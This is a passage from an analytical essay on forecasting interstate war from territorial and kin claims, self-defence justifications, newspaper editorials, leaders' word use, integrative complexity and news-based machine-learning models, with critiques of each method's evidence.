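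*The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) Identity Claims Dataset, 1946-2021* (Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) lists 111 identity claims, of which 45 were still open at the end of 2021. The state making the claim may want better treatment for its ethnic kin in another state, independence for them, or union with them. Claims that seek union are called irredentist.

The risk of escalation varies with what a state demands for its kin abroad. *Russia's land grabs in Ukraine could break the international order* (Mitchell, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) uses an earlier count of 133 cases. In 53 percent, the challenger asked only for better treatment, as Austria did from 1955 for German speakers in Italy. In 15 percent it supported independence, and in 32 percent it wanted union, as Somalia did with the Somali areas of Ethiopia and Kenya. The article reports that escalation was much more likely when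 the challenger wanted independence or union, but gives no rates. It also reports that war was much more likely where disputes over land and kin coincided. About a third of the 843 territorial claims involve kin living on the disputed land.

Analysts should therefore pay close attention when a government changes its demand. A minister who has asked for minority-language schools for twenty years reveals little by asking again. If he starts to call for the region's independence, his government has moved into a more dangerous group of cases, as Russia did over eastern Ukraine.

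Whether the minority really suffers seems to matter much less. In *Inside Irredentism* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2016), David Siroky and Christopher Hale examined actual and potential cases of irredentism around the world from 1946 to 2014. They define irredentism as the use of military force to take territory on the basis of shared ethnicity. Governments often presented it as a rescue, as Germany did over the Sudetenland, Serbia in Croatia and Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh. Yet differences in discrimination against the minority explained little about where irredentism happened, "except rhetorically".

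The conditions that did predict irredentism were inside the state that wanted the land. It was most likely where the largest ethnic group had a big majority but a relatively weak economic position, and where elections gave all the power to the winner. Siroky and Hale argue that politicians in such countries can win votes by promising to unite the nation, which draws attention away from economic grievances.

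Investigating how the minority is treated can help show whether a stated reason is a pretext. It is less likely to help forecast an attack, because many governments mistreat minorities whose kin states never attack. Better protection for the minority may be worthwhile for its own sake, but on this evidence it would not usually remove the main cause of an attack.

Fewer than 4 percent of the potential cases in Siroky and Hale's data turned into irredentist conflicts. This is far below the rates for territorial claims because the data include every case where a state's majority has kin across a border, and most of those states never make a claim. Democracy as such made little difference. Conflict followed in 5.8 percent of potential cases where the kin state was a democracy with majoritarian elections, 4.5 percent where it was a military or personal dictatorship, 3.1 percent where it was a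 one-party dictatorship, and 1.2 percent where it was a democracy with proportional representation.

### Kinship combined with a lost past

*War in Ukraine*, published by the research institute PRIO, notes that states whose kin live without political power in a neighbouring state are significantly more likely to make territorial claims or fight militarized disputes. The risk is higher still when nationalists can use history to support their claims. *The Future Is History* (Cederman, Pengl and colleagues, 2024) describes a story they often tell, in which the nation was once united and free, foreigners divided or oppressed it, and its leaders will now restore it.

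The researchers analysed maps rather than speeches. They used 73 historical maps to work out where European ethnic groups had lived since the early nineteenth century, and compared these areas with state borders going back to 1100. They looked for earlier states that had held at least two-thirds of a group's present territory and that its nationalists could plausibly claim as their own. For example, a Wallachian prince briefly ruled most Romanian-speaking lands around 1600. Romanian nationalists later made him a hero, and in 1916 Romania entered the First World War to take Transylvania from Austria-Hungary.

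Where a state had kin under foreign rule and could point to past unity with them, its risk of starting a dispute with deaths was higher by 320 percent of the average for all pairs of European states. Its risk of making a territorial claim on behalf of kin was higher by 413 percent. These results hold after the researchers allow for the presence of kin across the border, earlier conflicts and many other differences between states. Even very short periods of past unity seem to raise the risk.

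The risk is very small to begin with, so it remains small even after a fourfold increase. Cederman and colleagues point out that many more pairs of states have a plausible golden age than ever fight over one. They also measured only whether a government had a history it could use to tell such a story. Expert ratings of how governments have justified their rule since 1900 are better evidence that the story itself matters, because a lost golden age predicted conflict mainly where the government promoted nationalism.

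Force can follow these claims even when leaders don't believe them. *Russian Irredentism*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that irredentist claims are often insincere, since a government that kills its supposed kin is unlikely to be trying to save them. Cederman and colleagues think the outcome depends more on whether the story persuades enough people than on whether leaders are sincere.

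Some governments go beyond speeches and give passports to their kin abroad. This is a bigger commitment, because the government takes on obligations to new citizens. It also lets the government say that it is defending its own nationals, which sounds closer to self-defence than protecting foreigners who share its language.

From 2002 Russia gave passports to most residents of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. In August 2008 Georgian forces attacked South Ossetia's main town, and Russia invaded Georgia, saying that it had to protect its citizens. But Hungary has offered easy citizenship to ethnic Hungarians abroad since 2011, and more than a million people have accepted. Romania has given passports to large numbers of Moldovans. Neither programme has been followed by war. Russia already had troops in both Georgian regions, while Hungary had none among its new citizens.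 Giving out passports is probably most useful as a warning sign when the government also has forces nearby. Even then, an invasion may be years away, since Russia's programme began about six years before it invaded Georgia.

### Claims of self-defence

Rulers in earlier centuries could choose from many lawful reasons for war. *War Manifestos*, by Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, collects more than 350 documents from 1492 to 1945 in which one sovereign publicly justified war against another. The reasons include self-defence, broken treaties, damage to property, threats to trade, disputed inheritances, religion, unpaid debts and the protection of suffering people. Under the law of the time, a state could fight over almost any legal wrong once peaceful remedies had failed. It could not lawfully fight just to gain land, so a ruler who wanted land had to give a lawful reason for the war.

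Rulers often gave several justifications for war at once. In a 1673 letter, the Dutch government cited self-defence, the balance of power and trade in its case against England. The English king answered the letter point by point, and the two states fought.

The UN Charter left governments with three legal grounds for using force abroad: self-defence, the Security Council's authorisation and the other state's consent. A president who wanted to fight Mexico over unpaid debts, as Polk was ready to do in 1846, would now have to call the war self-defence. Governments with very different motives therefore give the same reason, and an analyst learns less from it.

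Another reason self-defence is a poor warning sign is that governments often claim it in peacetime, such as when they ask for a larger military budget, hold an exercise, sign an alliance or answer a neighbour's criticism. If such claims appear in half of the cases where no attack follows, they can at most double the odds of an attack, even if they come before every attack. Open claims to land are much rarer, so they could in principle raise the odds much more. More specific security claims may also be better warning signs, because a statement that a particular neighbour will attack within days is less common in peacetime than a general reference to threats.

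The war manifestos collected by Hathaway and colleagues show which reasons rulers gave for war, but not how often rulers gave the same reasons and stayed at peace. The collection includes a document only if its purpose was to justify war, so almost every case in it was already close to war. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how often these claims are followed by force.

Some crises over such claims ended without war. In 1837 British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. The United States demanded reparation, and when New York prosecuted a Canadian deputy sheriff over the attack, Britain's foreign secretary warned that executing him would mean war. In 1842 a British envoy admitted that his country had violated American territory and regretted that it had not apologised sooner, and the American government closed the matter.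 In 1790 Britain demanded compensation after Spain seized British ships at Nootka Sound, on the Pacific coast of North America, and it settled when Spain agreed to pay.

Despite the threats, both governments with a grievance accepted a serious offer when they received one. In most of the replies in the collection, however, the accused ruler rejected every charge and added some of his own, and war followed.

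Today the nearest thing to a manifesto is the letter that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires, in which a state that uses force in self-defence must immediately report its measures to the Security Council. These letters are a valuable record of the reasons governments give, but they are nearly useless as a warning because they report measures already taken. The United States sent its letter about Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, the day it began bombing. A collection of these letters also has the same gap as the manifestos, because it leaves out governments that spoke of self-defence but never used force.

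Gibler and Miller (2023) argue in *Codebook for War Declaration Militarized Interstate Incidents (MIIs)* that even declarations of war often only signal a government's preferences and coincide with force only some of the time. Argentina, for example, declared war on Germany in March 1945 but did not fight. Gibler and Miller therefore list declarations separately from uses of force.

### Places at risk, not dates

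The rates for territorial claims can help an analyst decide which borders to watch, but they are of very little use in predicting when force will follow. If a claim leads to a dispute about once in 30 years, the chance in any given month is roughly 1 in 360. A claim that has been open for decades was also open in all the months without a dispute, so its existence doesn't show when the risk is higher. Kikuta makes the same point about territory that international norms allow more than one state to claim. The status of such territory changes only occasionally, so it can't explain why states fight in particular periods.

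Researchers have found a few other factors that might explain the timing. In Cederman and colleagues' data, states with a lost golden age started deadly disputes mainly in years of unusual instability in Europe, when wars and upheavals distracted the great powers. A forecaster could watch for such periods, although they raise the risk along many borders at once.

Kikuta tested whether oil and gas discoveries lead to military conflict. Companies choose where to drill, but whether a given number of exploratory wells finds a giant field is largely luck, so places with and without a discovery can be compared fairly. In areas that more than one state could claim, a giant discovery raised the likelihood of military conflict by about 12 percentage points. Discoveries in general had no significant effect. The effect in disputable areas lasted for several decades, so an analyst cannot use the date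 of a discovery to predict when fighting will start.

Old rates may also be a poor guide to the present. Of the claims that began between 1900 and 1945, 33 percent led to deaths, compared with 13 percent of those that began between 1990 and 2001. Part of the fall may be real, as Frederick and colleagues believe. But the data end in 2001, so the newest claims had at most twelve years to turn violent, while some of the older ones had a century.

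These shares may also be too high because violent claims leave more evidence than peaceful ones. A war over a province is well documented in archives and newspapers, but historians may overlook a demand that a foreign minister made twice and then dropped. Many earlier studies looked only at armed conflicts and so missed every claim that stayed peaceful. ICOW's researchers tried to correct this by identifying claims before looking for violence, but they can't have found every peaceful one. If they missed 400, an invented number, the true share of claims with a militarized dispute would be 28 percent instead of 42, and the share with deaths 19 percent instead of 28.

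The figures count disputes between the two states over the territory, including any in which the state that holds the land made the first threat or fired the first shot, so they also do not show how often the challenger attacked. To forecast aggression by the challenger, an analyst would have to check who started each dispute.

Finally, some of the claims were not public. ICOW accepts official statements and documents that governments kept secret at the time, as long as they demand sovereignty over a specific territory. This suits a history of territorial claims, but an analyst who followed every speech and newspaper would have missed those claims until the archives opened. The share of conflicts with an earlier recorded claim is therefore an upper limit on the share that analysts could have anticipated from public claims.

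## Measuring editorials and leaders' speeches

A claim to land can stay open for thirty years without a fight, so forecasters need an indicator that changes from month to month to tell when the danger is rising. Newspaper editorials and leaders' speeches can provide one, and researchers have tried to quantify them by counting hostile articles or measuring how leaders talk. Most of these measures appeared to work on past wars, but researchers have tested very few of them on crises whose outcomes were still unknown.

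### Counting hostile editorials

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch suggested that the attention newspapers give to an enemy country could serve as an early warning system. He reasoned that democracies have to build public support before a war and that even dictatorships find it useful. W. Ben Hunt, in *Getting to War* (1997), turned the idea into a method meant to work whether or not a country's press is free. Montgomery (2003), in *Bush, the Media & the New American Way*, describes how it works:

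1. Choose the newspaper closest to the people in power. For the United States, Hunt used the *Wall Street Journal* under Republican presidents and the *New York Times* under Democrats.
2. Collect its editorials about one possible target.
3. Label each editorial as analytical or critical. An analytical editorial is cautious, deals mainly with what the other state is doing and proposes no violent solution. A critical one uses harsh words or name-calling and justifies unilateral action or threatens to escalate.
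4. Count the critical editorials in each month.
5. Fit a logit model, which converts the count into a probability of war.

In a logit model with only one input, the odds of war are

odds = e^(a + bn)

where n is the number of critical editorials in a month, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit past cases. Each extra editorial multiplies the odds by e^b. With invented values of −6 for a and 3 for b, a month with no critical editorials gives a 0.2 percent chance of war, one gives 5 percent, two give 50 percent and three give 95 percent.

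Hunt compared pairs of states that went to war with pairs that did not. According to Montgomery, two or more critical editorials preceded the war in all but 2 of 139 cases, and no pair in the no-war sample had more than one. The signal was most reliable in the last month before the fighting.

If all 139 cases were wars, Hunt's recall was almost 99 percent, far better than anything else in this field. But Montgomery does not make clear whether the 139 include the peaceful pairs. She also lists one of the two failures as "Iran-Uganda", though Iran and Uganda never fought a war. She presumably meant Tanzania and Uganda, which fought each other in 1978 and 1979.

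The other failure was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Hunt said he missed both wars because he couldn't get the leading newspaper from Iraq or from Uganda. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it also means that analysts can't rely on the method when they can't get the newspaper. In 1998, when Hunt was planning weekly forecasts for China, he said that some Chinese papers reached the United States weeks too late to be useful (Southern Methodist University, 1998).

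The absence of false alarms in the no-war sample is harder to interpret. In a hypothetical sample of 100 peaceful pairs, finding no false alarms would still be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. If only 1 percent of the pairs an analyst watches go to war, that rate would make three out of four alarms false.

The probabilities from the logit model also depend on the proportion of wars in the researcher's sample. If half the sampled pairs went to war, but only one pair in a hundred does in reality, the researcher has to divide the model's odds by 99. The 95 percent in the invented example then falls to 17 percent.

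Hunt also studied the Gulf War of 1991, using editorials from 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, to 15 January 1991. Hunt later said that the *Journal* had complained more about Iraq before that war than about any country since the Second World War. But every newspaper reader already knew there was a crisis, so the editorials could at most help to predict whether the United States would fight.

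### The *Wall Street Journal* and Iraq

Montgomery applied the method to the next war with Iraq in an unreviewed conference paper. She collected the *Journal*'s editorials that mentioned Bush, Hussein or Iraq and were published between 12 September 2001 and 12 March 2003, eight days before the invasion began on 20 March. She and two graduate students then labelled the 78 that dealt with Iraq.

Each cell below gives the number of critical editorials out of all those on Iraq in that month.

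| Month | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| February | | 0 of 1 | 5 of 8 |
| March | | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 (to 12 March) |
| April | | 2 of 4 | |
| May | | 0 of 1 | |
| June | | none | |
| July | | 0 of 1 | |
| August | | 3 of 4 | |
| September | 1 of 8 (from 12 September) | 4 of 11 | |
| October | 0 of 2 | 7 of 9 | |
| November | 1 of 1 | 4 of 5 | |
| December | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 | |
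| Total | 4 of 14 | 26 of 45 | 15 of 19 |

The share of critical editorials rose from 29 percent in late 2001 to 58 percent in 2002 and 79 percent in early 2003. Montgomery concluded that Bush would order an invasion, and that Hunt's simple counts were enough to predict it. She was right about the invasion, but she finished the paper in March 2003, when some 250,000 troops were already deployed around Iraq.

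The number of critical editorials met the threshold of two in December 2001, fifteen months before the war. It dropped below two in January and February 2002, rose to two in March and April, and fell to zero from May to July. It stayed at three or more from August onwards.

An analyst who treated every month with two or more critical editorials as a warning of war would have given ten warnings by the end of February 2003. If a warning counts as correct only when war starts in the following month, nine were wrong and the precision is 10 percent. If war can start at any time within a year, only the first was wrong and the precision is 90 percent.

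The months without critical editorials were also misleading. When British officials noted in July 2002 that Washington saw military action as inevitable, the *Journal* had published none about Iraq since April.

A higher threshold would have been reached closer to the date. The count first reached five in October 2002, when Congress was voting on the use of force, and stayed at five from January 2003. But anyone can find a threshold that fits one war after looking at the counts, and it would be useful only if it also worked for the next war.

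The December signal fit what the government was doing, since Bush had asked for a new war plan for Iraq in November 2001. But it may have reflected only the newspaper's own opinion. On 21 September 2001 the *Journal* had already written that the terrorist threat would not vanish until Saddam Hussein did. Its editors were private citizens who wanted the war and pressed Bush to start it, so their editorials were not justification rhetoric in the strict sense. Hunt's explanation was that editors and leaders in a democracy share interests and backgrounds. If so, the editorials show what the president's allies want, which he may or may not do.

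The labels were reasonably consistent. Montgomery reports 80 and 85 percent agreement between coders, who then settled their differences by discussion. Two people labelling these editorials at random, each calling 58 percent of them critical, would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, the coders' agreement is about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in a month with two or three editorials, one changed label can turn the signal on or off. The coders also knew that an invasion was probably coming, which may have made some editorials sound more warlike to them.

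The largest gap is the lack of a comparison with countries that the United States did not invade. In January 2002 Bush named Iran and North Korea alongside Iraq as an "axis of evil", and the *Journal* had written of military targets in Syria, Sudan, Libya and Algeria the previous September. The United States invaded none of those six other countries in the period. If the *Journal* published two critical editorials in a month about any of them, the method produced a false alarm that Montgomery's search could not find.

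Hunt has since moved from editorials to software that follows storylines across millions of news articles. Four days after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Hunt (2025) argued in *The Words Behind the War* that the preparations had been visible for five months. His most useful finding is that statements that Iran "cannot be allowed" to have a bomb rose sharply only when an attack was planned. The claim that Iran was days away from a bomb appeared about as often in 2021, 2022 and 2023 as in 2025, so it was worthless as a warning. This contrast is close to his old distinction between analytical and critical editorials, and it gives forecasters a reason to count demands for action separately from descriptions of danger.

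Hunt was analyzing an attack that had already happened, however, and his newsletter markets this kind of analysis to investors. The largest jump in the storylines also came after Israel began bombing Iran in June, when journalists had obvious reasons to write about war. He did name a signal to watch next, a rise in talk of regime change, which he took to mean that American war aims were about to grow. By March 2026 his newsletter, Epsilon Theory, was writing about an "Iran War". Whether his prediction was right depends on how soon he meant the war aims would grow.

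### Pronouns and words about power

Editors and presidents choose their adjectives deliberately, so the psychologist James Pennebaker looks at words that speakers hardly notice, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. English has fewer than 200 common words of this kind, but they make up more than half of everyday speech. His software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of its categories.

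Chung and Pennebaker (2011), in *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior*, analyzed George W. Bush's unscripted remarks at more than 600 meetings with the press. His use of "I" fell most strikingly from August 2002. They suggest that he may have decided on war then. A leader who has decided on war may think less about himself and more about the task, and has to speak carefully to keep the plan secret.

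Their account is plausible, but the date of the decision is a guess based partly on the drop in Bush's use of "I", so the drop can't confirm that the decision caused it. Bush also used "I" much less after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The war in Afghanistan began within a month of the first of these drops, but the attacks explain both the drop and the war. No war followed the hurricane. Bush may have used "I" less whenever something serious took up his attention.

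Pennebaker, Ryan Boyd and Ashwini Ashokkumar tried the method on Vladimir Putin in a blog post of 20 February 2022, four days before Russia invaded Ukraine. They analysed 21 of his press conferences and interviews since 2004. In the five most recent, all since January, Putin used "I" and related words 25 to 35 percent less than usual. His use of polite expressions and words about risk had almost doubled. Planet Word's *Putin, Bush, and Pronouns* (2022) reprints the post.

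The team made this forecast publicly before the event, which is rare in this field. But it came late, and in December they had judged that Putin was not committed to any aggressive action. They stress that such a drop can have many causes other than a plan to invade.

The type of event may explain the drop. The figures for 2004 to 2019 come from the long press conference that Putin holds each December. In early 2022 he often met the press alongside visiting leaders such as Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz, where a host is expected to thank his guest and speak for his country. Chung and Pennebaker warn that people use words differently in different settings, and that honest formal speech can look like dishonest informal speech. A baseline with one event a year also can't show how much Putin's pronoun use varies within a year, so it's unclear how unusual a 30 percent drop is.

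Detecting lies would be even more useful for spotting pretexts, but attempts to do so have had modest results. According to Chung and Pennebaker, word counts separated true from false statements about 67 percent of the time in experiments with students. The figure was 77 percent for statements by Bush administration officials about Iraq, but they consider it inflated because it depended on which statements the researchers selected. In 2011 they thought it inconceivable that any method could reliably detect real lies more than 80 percent of the time. Word counts are also unlikely to flag a false claim that an official sincerely believes.

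Other researchers count words linked to motives. The Belgian psychologist Robert Hogenraad compared words about power, such as "invade" and "ambition", with words about friendly relations, such as "courteous" and "mate". According to Chung and Pennebaker's summary of his work, the gap between the two widened as war approached. The texts included a chronology of events before the Second World War, speeches by Georgia's president Mikheil Saakashvili, two novels, and Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis ended without a war, so finding the same pattern there counts against using it as a warning of war. Also, a person writing a memoir or a novel already knows how the story ends.

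The best-known work on power motives is *Roots of War* by the psychologist David Winter. In their review, *Prophesying War*, Stone and Quinn (2019) questioned Winter's methods, his criteria for what counts as a conflict and his interpretation of speeches and diplomatic messages.

### Integrative complexity

Researchers have tested another measure of style, integrative complexity, for much longer. It describes the structure of someone's reasoning, regardless of their opinion. A leader who says the enemy is evil and must be stopped scores low. A leader who recognises that each side has its own fears scores higher, and one who explains how those fears intensify each other scores higher still.

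*War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) scored the integrative complexity of UN General Assembly speeches on the Middle East by representatives of Israel, Egypt, Syria, the United States and the Soviet Union. The speeches came from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity fell significantly in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, except in Soviet speeches. Israel's fell the most, although Egypt and Syria were the attackers in 1973. The measure may therefore detect whether a government expects conflict rather than whether it plans to start one.

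Suedfeld and colleagues ended their study by speculating that the low scores of Israeli and Arab speeches in 1976 might reflect the civil war in Lebanon or might predict a major outbreak of fighting soon. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 1978, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. Almost any outcome would have been consistent with the study, because it offered two explanations and gave no date for the fighting.

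Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, later studied surprise attacks using documents from nine twentieth-century crises. The attackers' complexity fell between three months before the attack and two to four weeks before it. The victims' complexity rose in the last weeks, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack. A fall that is complete two weeks before an attack would give useful warning to someone who can score documents as they appear.

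All nine crises ended in an attack, so they can't show how often complexity falls when no attack follows. Suedfeld and Bluck cite earlier studies that found no such fall when governments settled a dispute by negotiation. This is the right comparison, but an analyst also needs to know how often complexity falls in the many crises that end without a settlement or an attack.

Wallace, Suedfeld and Thachuk (1993) found that changes in the complexity of leaders' statements gave good early warning of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, one of the two cases that Hunt's method missed. Their method did not need a particular newspaper, as Hunt's did, but like Hunt they studied a war that had already taken place.

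A much larger test gave weaker results. Morrison's *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023) used a computer program to score 95 million words by 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders. The program only approximates the scores that trained readers give. Morrison then compared the scores with 142 international crises between 1918 and 2019 that involved these countries.

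Complexity was low in the two months before a crisis began. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the size of the effect matters more for forecasting. If Morrison's coefficient of −1.07 comes from an ordinary logistic regression, a one-point drop in complexity would multiply the odds of a crisis by about 2.9. One point is a large change, however, because the average scores during all the crises lay between 1.29 and 2.58. A drop of 0.3 would multiply the odds by about 1.4, raising a 10 percent chance of a crisis to about 13 percent. A crisis also doesn't imply that the state will attack, since another state may have started it and most crises end without war.

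During a crisis, low complexity was associated with a more violent response. The association disappeared when Morrison accounted for the gravity of the threat and whether violence had triggered the crisis. A recent attack on their forces may lead leaders both to reason more simply and to use force.

The pattern is uneven across crises. The lowest score overall was for the United States in the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin crisis, which led to war. But American scores were also among the lowest in the Taiwan Strait and Berlin crises of 1958, and the United States fought neither China nor the Soviet Union over them. The Soviet Union, which had issued the Berlin ultimatum, had one of the highest scores in that crisis.

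Two opposite theories could explain a mixed result. Leaders who reason simply may overlook compromises and so drift into war, or they may look so stubborn that opponents leave them alone. Morrison's later dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), found that lower complexity went with heavier reliance on violence and with more deaths, which favours the first theory. The initial result for who starts the violence, the question that matters most for predicting aggression, was not statistically significant.

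### *Words of War* and leakage

The most impressive score comes from what resembles a student machine-learning exercise, predicting from the text of a presidential speech whether the United States will enter a major war within a year. In *Words of War*, Scott, Genz and colleagues (2024) used 964 speeches given since 1801, labelling 81 as prewar and the other 883 as peaceful.

The team trained four neural networks on 80 percent of the speeches, used 10 percent to check progress and tested the networks on the remaining 10 percent. The best AUC was 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.929.

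Leakage, which occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, probably inflates these figures a great deal. If they held for future speeches, forecasting American wars would be nearly a solved problem.

Scott and colleagues do not state whether they split the speeches at random or by date. A random split is the usual default, but it would be a serious mistake here because presidents gave several of the 81 prewar speeches before the same war. Suppose there were about seven speeches per war and 80% of speeches were used for training. The chance that a test speech had none of its other six in the training set would be 0.2 to the power of 6, or about 1 in 16,000. For almost every test speech, the network would have trained on others by the same president, from the same year and about the same dispute.

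A classifier trained and tested on speeches from the same prewar period could do well without learning anything about how presidents prepare a country for war. If a training speech from early 1846 mentions Texas and Mexico and is labeled "prewar", the classifier can easily label another speech with the same names and the same president's turns of phrase. Those cues are useless for predicting the next war, which will have a different enemy and probably a different president.

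Resampling can make the problem worse. Because only 8 percent of the speeches were prewar, the team used a technique called SMOTE to create artificial ones. SMOTE represents each speech as a list of numbers, x, finds a similar speech of the same class, z, and makes a new one between them:

new speech = x + λ(z − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The team also discarded some of the peaceful speeches.

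This resampling is a reasonable way to stop a network from ignoring the rare class if it is used only on training data. Scott and colleagues describe the resampling before they describe the split into training and test sets. If they also resampled first, some artificial speeches in the training set were partly made from real speeches in the test set, and vice versa. The network would then have been tested on blends of texts it had been trained on.

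A resampled test set also has far too large a share of prewar speeches. Suppose a network catches 93 percent of prewar speeches and wrongly flags 7 percent of peaceful ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 93 percent and its F1 score is 0.93. In the original collection, where 8 percent of speeches are prewar, the same network has a precision of 55 percent and an F1 score of 0.69. The AUC would be the same in both sets.

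The team may also have blended its data incorrectly. Language models such as BERT, one of the four networks, process text as a series of arbitrary code numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. If the team blended these numbers directly, the midpoint between the codes for two words would be the code for an unrelated third word.

BERT can process at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Many presidential addresses run to thousands of words, so the model may process only the greeting and opening remarks unless someone splits the speech into parts. A model that did extremely well on openings alone would more likely be recognising the period or the president than a case for war.

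Another problem is that the labels count any war the United States entered, including wars that began with an attack by someone else. The Korean War began in June 1950 with a North Korean invasion that surprised the US government. Every speech President Truman gave in the preceding months gets the label "prewar", although he was not preparing Americans for a war in Korea. A network that classifies those speeches correctly must be using something other than intent. The labels can also count an open request for war as a successful warning. Woodrow Wilson asked Congress on 2 April 1917 to declare war on Germany, and it did so on 6 April, so his request counts as prewar if the war starts with the declaration.

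### Testing forward in time

A fair test would give the model only information that an analyst could have had at the time. To judge a speech from January 1950, the researcher would train the model only on speeches up to the end of 1948. The researcher must leave out speeches from 1949 because most are less than a year old, so their labels are still uncertain. The researcher would then move forward a year, add the speeches whose labels are now settled, and repeat the process.

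The researcher would do any resampling within the training data and keep the natural mix of test speeches, with many peaceful ones and few prewar ones. The researcher would also have to set the warning threshold before seeing the test results. Hunt published his threshold of two editorials in 1997, so it meets this last condition for the Iraq war of 2003. That made the test useful, even though the result was disappointing.

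BERT adds another complication because its makers trained it on books and Wikipedia, which has long articles about all of America's major wars. Even if a researcher then shows it only speeches from before 1949, it has already learned from text written by people who knew about Korea and Vietnam.

An evaluation should count wars rather than speeches, because speeches before the same war depend on the same events. Seven correct flags before one war are therefore one success. Training a model on speeches up to 1948 would leave only about five major wars to test it on: Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even if the model caught all five, its true recall could be as low as 55 percent, because a model with that recall would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

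Better software cannot make up for the small number of American wars. Scott and colleagues suggest including speeches by leaders of other countries, which would add more wars and many more peaceful years to the data. But they caution that their study assumes a president needs the public's support before going to war. That may not be true of authoritarian rulers, whose speeches might follow a different pattern or contain no warning at all.

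## Forecasting models built on news and event data

Studies of American speeches can draw on only a handful of wars. Researchers who want more cases have to cover the whole world, which they can do with news archives because large newspapers and wire services have reported on most countries for decades. But the resulting forecasting models rely mainly on what journalists write, so they could succeed even if official justifications for war were useless as a warning.

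### From news reports to a probability

Some researchers train a model on the text of news articles. Others use event data, in which software turns each news report into a record of who did what to whom on which day, such as one government threatening another or two foreign ministers meeting. Researchers count the words or events for each pair of states in each month, so France and Belgium in March 1998 make one row in a table. The row also includes slow-changing facts, such as whether the two states share a border. After training on rows with known outcomes, the model gives a probability of conflict for each new row. Researchers should then check these probabilities against what happened in a period after the training data.

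Herlé (2023) built a table of this kind covering 187 states from 1995 to 2014 for *Catching the trigger?*, a master's thesis written at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. A new militarized interstate dispute began in 833 of the table's 4,173,840 rows, or about 1 in 5,000.

News may add little to a forecast that already accounts for geography and history. India and Pakistan share a border, have fought several wars and both claim Kashmir, so a model without any news would rank them among the likeliest pairs of states to fight every month. The fair comparison for a news-based model is therefore a structural baseline, a model that uses only slow-changing facts such as rivalry, past disputes, power and geography. Herlé considers Williford and Atkinson's 2019 model the best worldwide model of this kind. It predicted about 80 percent of conflict onsets in yearly data, but also many that never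 happened.

A structural baseline can also miss wars. Herlé points out that a model trained on data that treats the Soviet Union as a single country could not have forecast a war between Russia and Ukraine, because that pair of states did not exist in the data.

### Sixty million pages of newspapers

Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, made a weekly index of tension from old newspapers. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014), which Chadefaux co-wrote, describes the method. For every week from 1902 to 2011, Chadefaux searched Google News Archive, which held more than 60 million pages, for articles that mentioned a country together with a word such as "crisis", "clash", "fight" or "attack". More matches gave that country a higher score for the week.

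Helbing and colleagues prefer searching the news to using event data because a small event can be alarming and a large one harmless, and journalists at the time could often tell the difference. But the search is crude. One of their examples, a headline from the summer of 1914, reported that the British foreign secretary was seeking a conference to avert a general conflict and that France and Italy had agreed. It would raise both countries' scores, although they were supporting an effort to keep the peace. France went to war that August, while Italy stayed out until May 1915.

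Over the whole period, scores were significantly higher before wars than at other times, and they typically began to rise well before the fighting. Chadefaux reports that the index improved forecasts more than a year ahead of interstate wars and six months ahead of civil wars. It improved both the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for war, 0 for no war).

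Chadefaux also reports forecasting wars a few months before they began "with up to 85% confidence". An earlier abstract of the study, which Chadefaux wrote for an Oxford Internet Institute conference, shows that this can't be the share of all warnings that came true. It gives the same 85 percent for a war within the next year, but the model forecast over 70 percent of large wars and raised false alarms in 16 percent of observations. At those rates, 85 percent of warnings could come true only if war followed more than half of all observations. If war followed 2 percent of them, an invented but more realistic figure, about 8 percent of warnings would come true.

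The 85 percent figure is probably closer to accuracy, which is a poor guide when wars are rare. With the same hypothetical 2 percent, a model with the rates in the conference abstract would be right in about 84 percent of cases, mainly because it correctly predicts no war in quiet weeks. "Up to" also means that 85 percent was the best result, not the usual one.

The index scores countries one at a time, so it can't show who will attack whom. In the summer of 1939, a warning for Poland would have been as correct as one for Germany. The list of wars also includes civil wars.

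It is also unclear how much the index adds to a strong baseline. According to Helbing and colleagues, it gave earlier warning than existing models after allowing for factors such as regime type, relative power and military spending. But words like "fight" and "attack" also appear in reports of border skirmishes, so the index may partly record recent clashes. A baseline that included the date of the last clash would be harder to improve on.

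### Which country and which year

Many risk factors show where a war is likely but not when. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mueller and Rauh, 2018) shows this with democracy scores. Democratic countries have fewer civil wars on average, but within a single country the democracy score tended to rise as conflict approached. A model that had learned from differences between countries would therefore lower its estimate of the risk just before the war. Similarly, a well-known index of state fragility still showed improvement in Syria, Libya and Egypt shortly before the violence of 2011.

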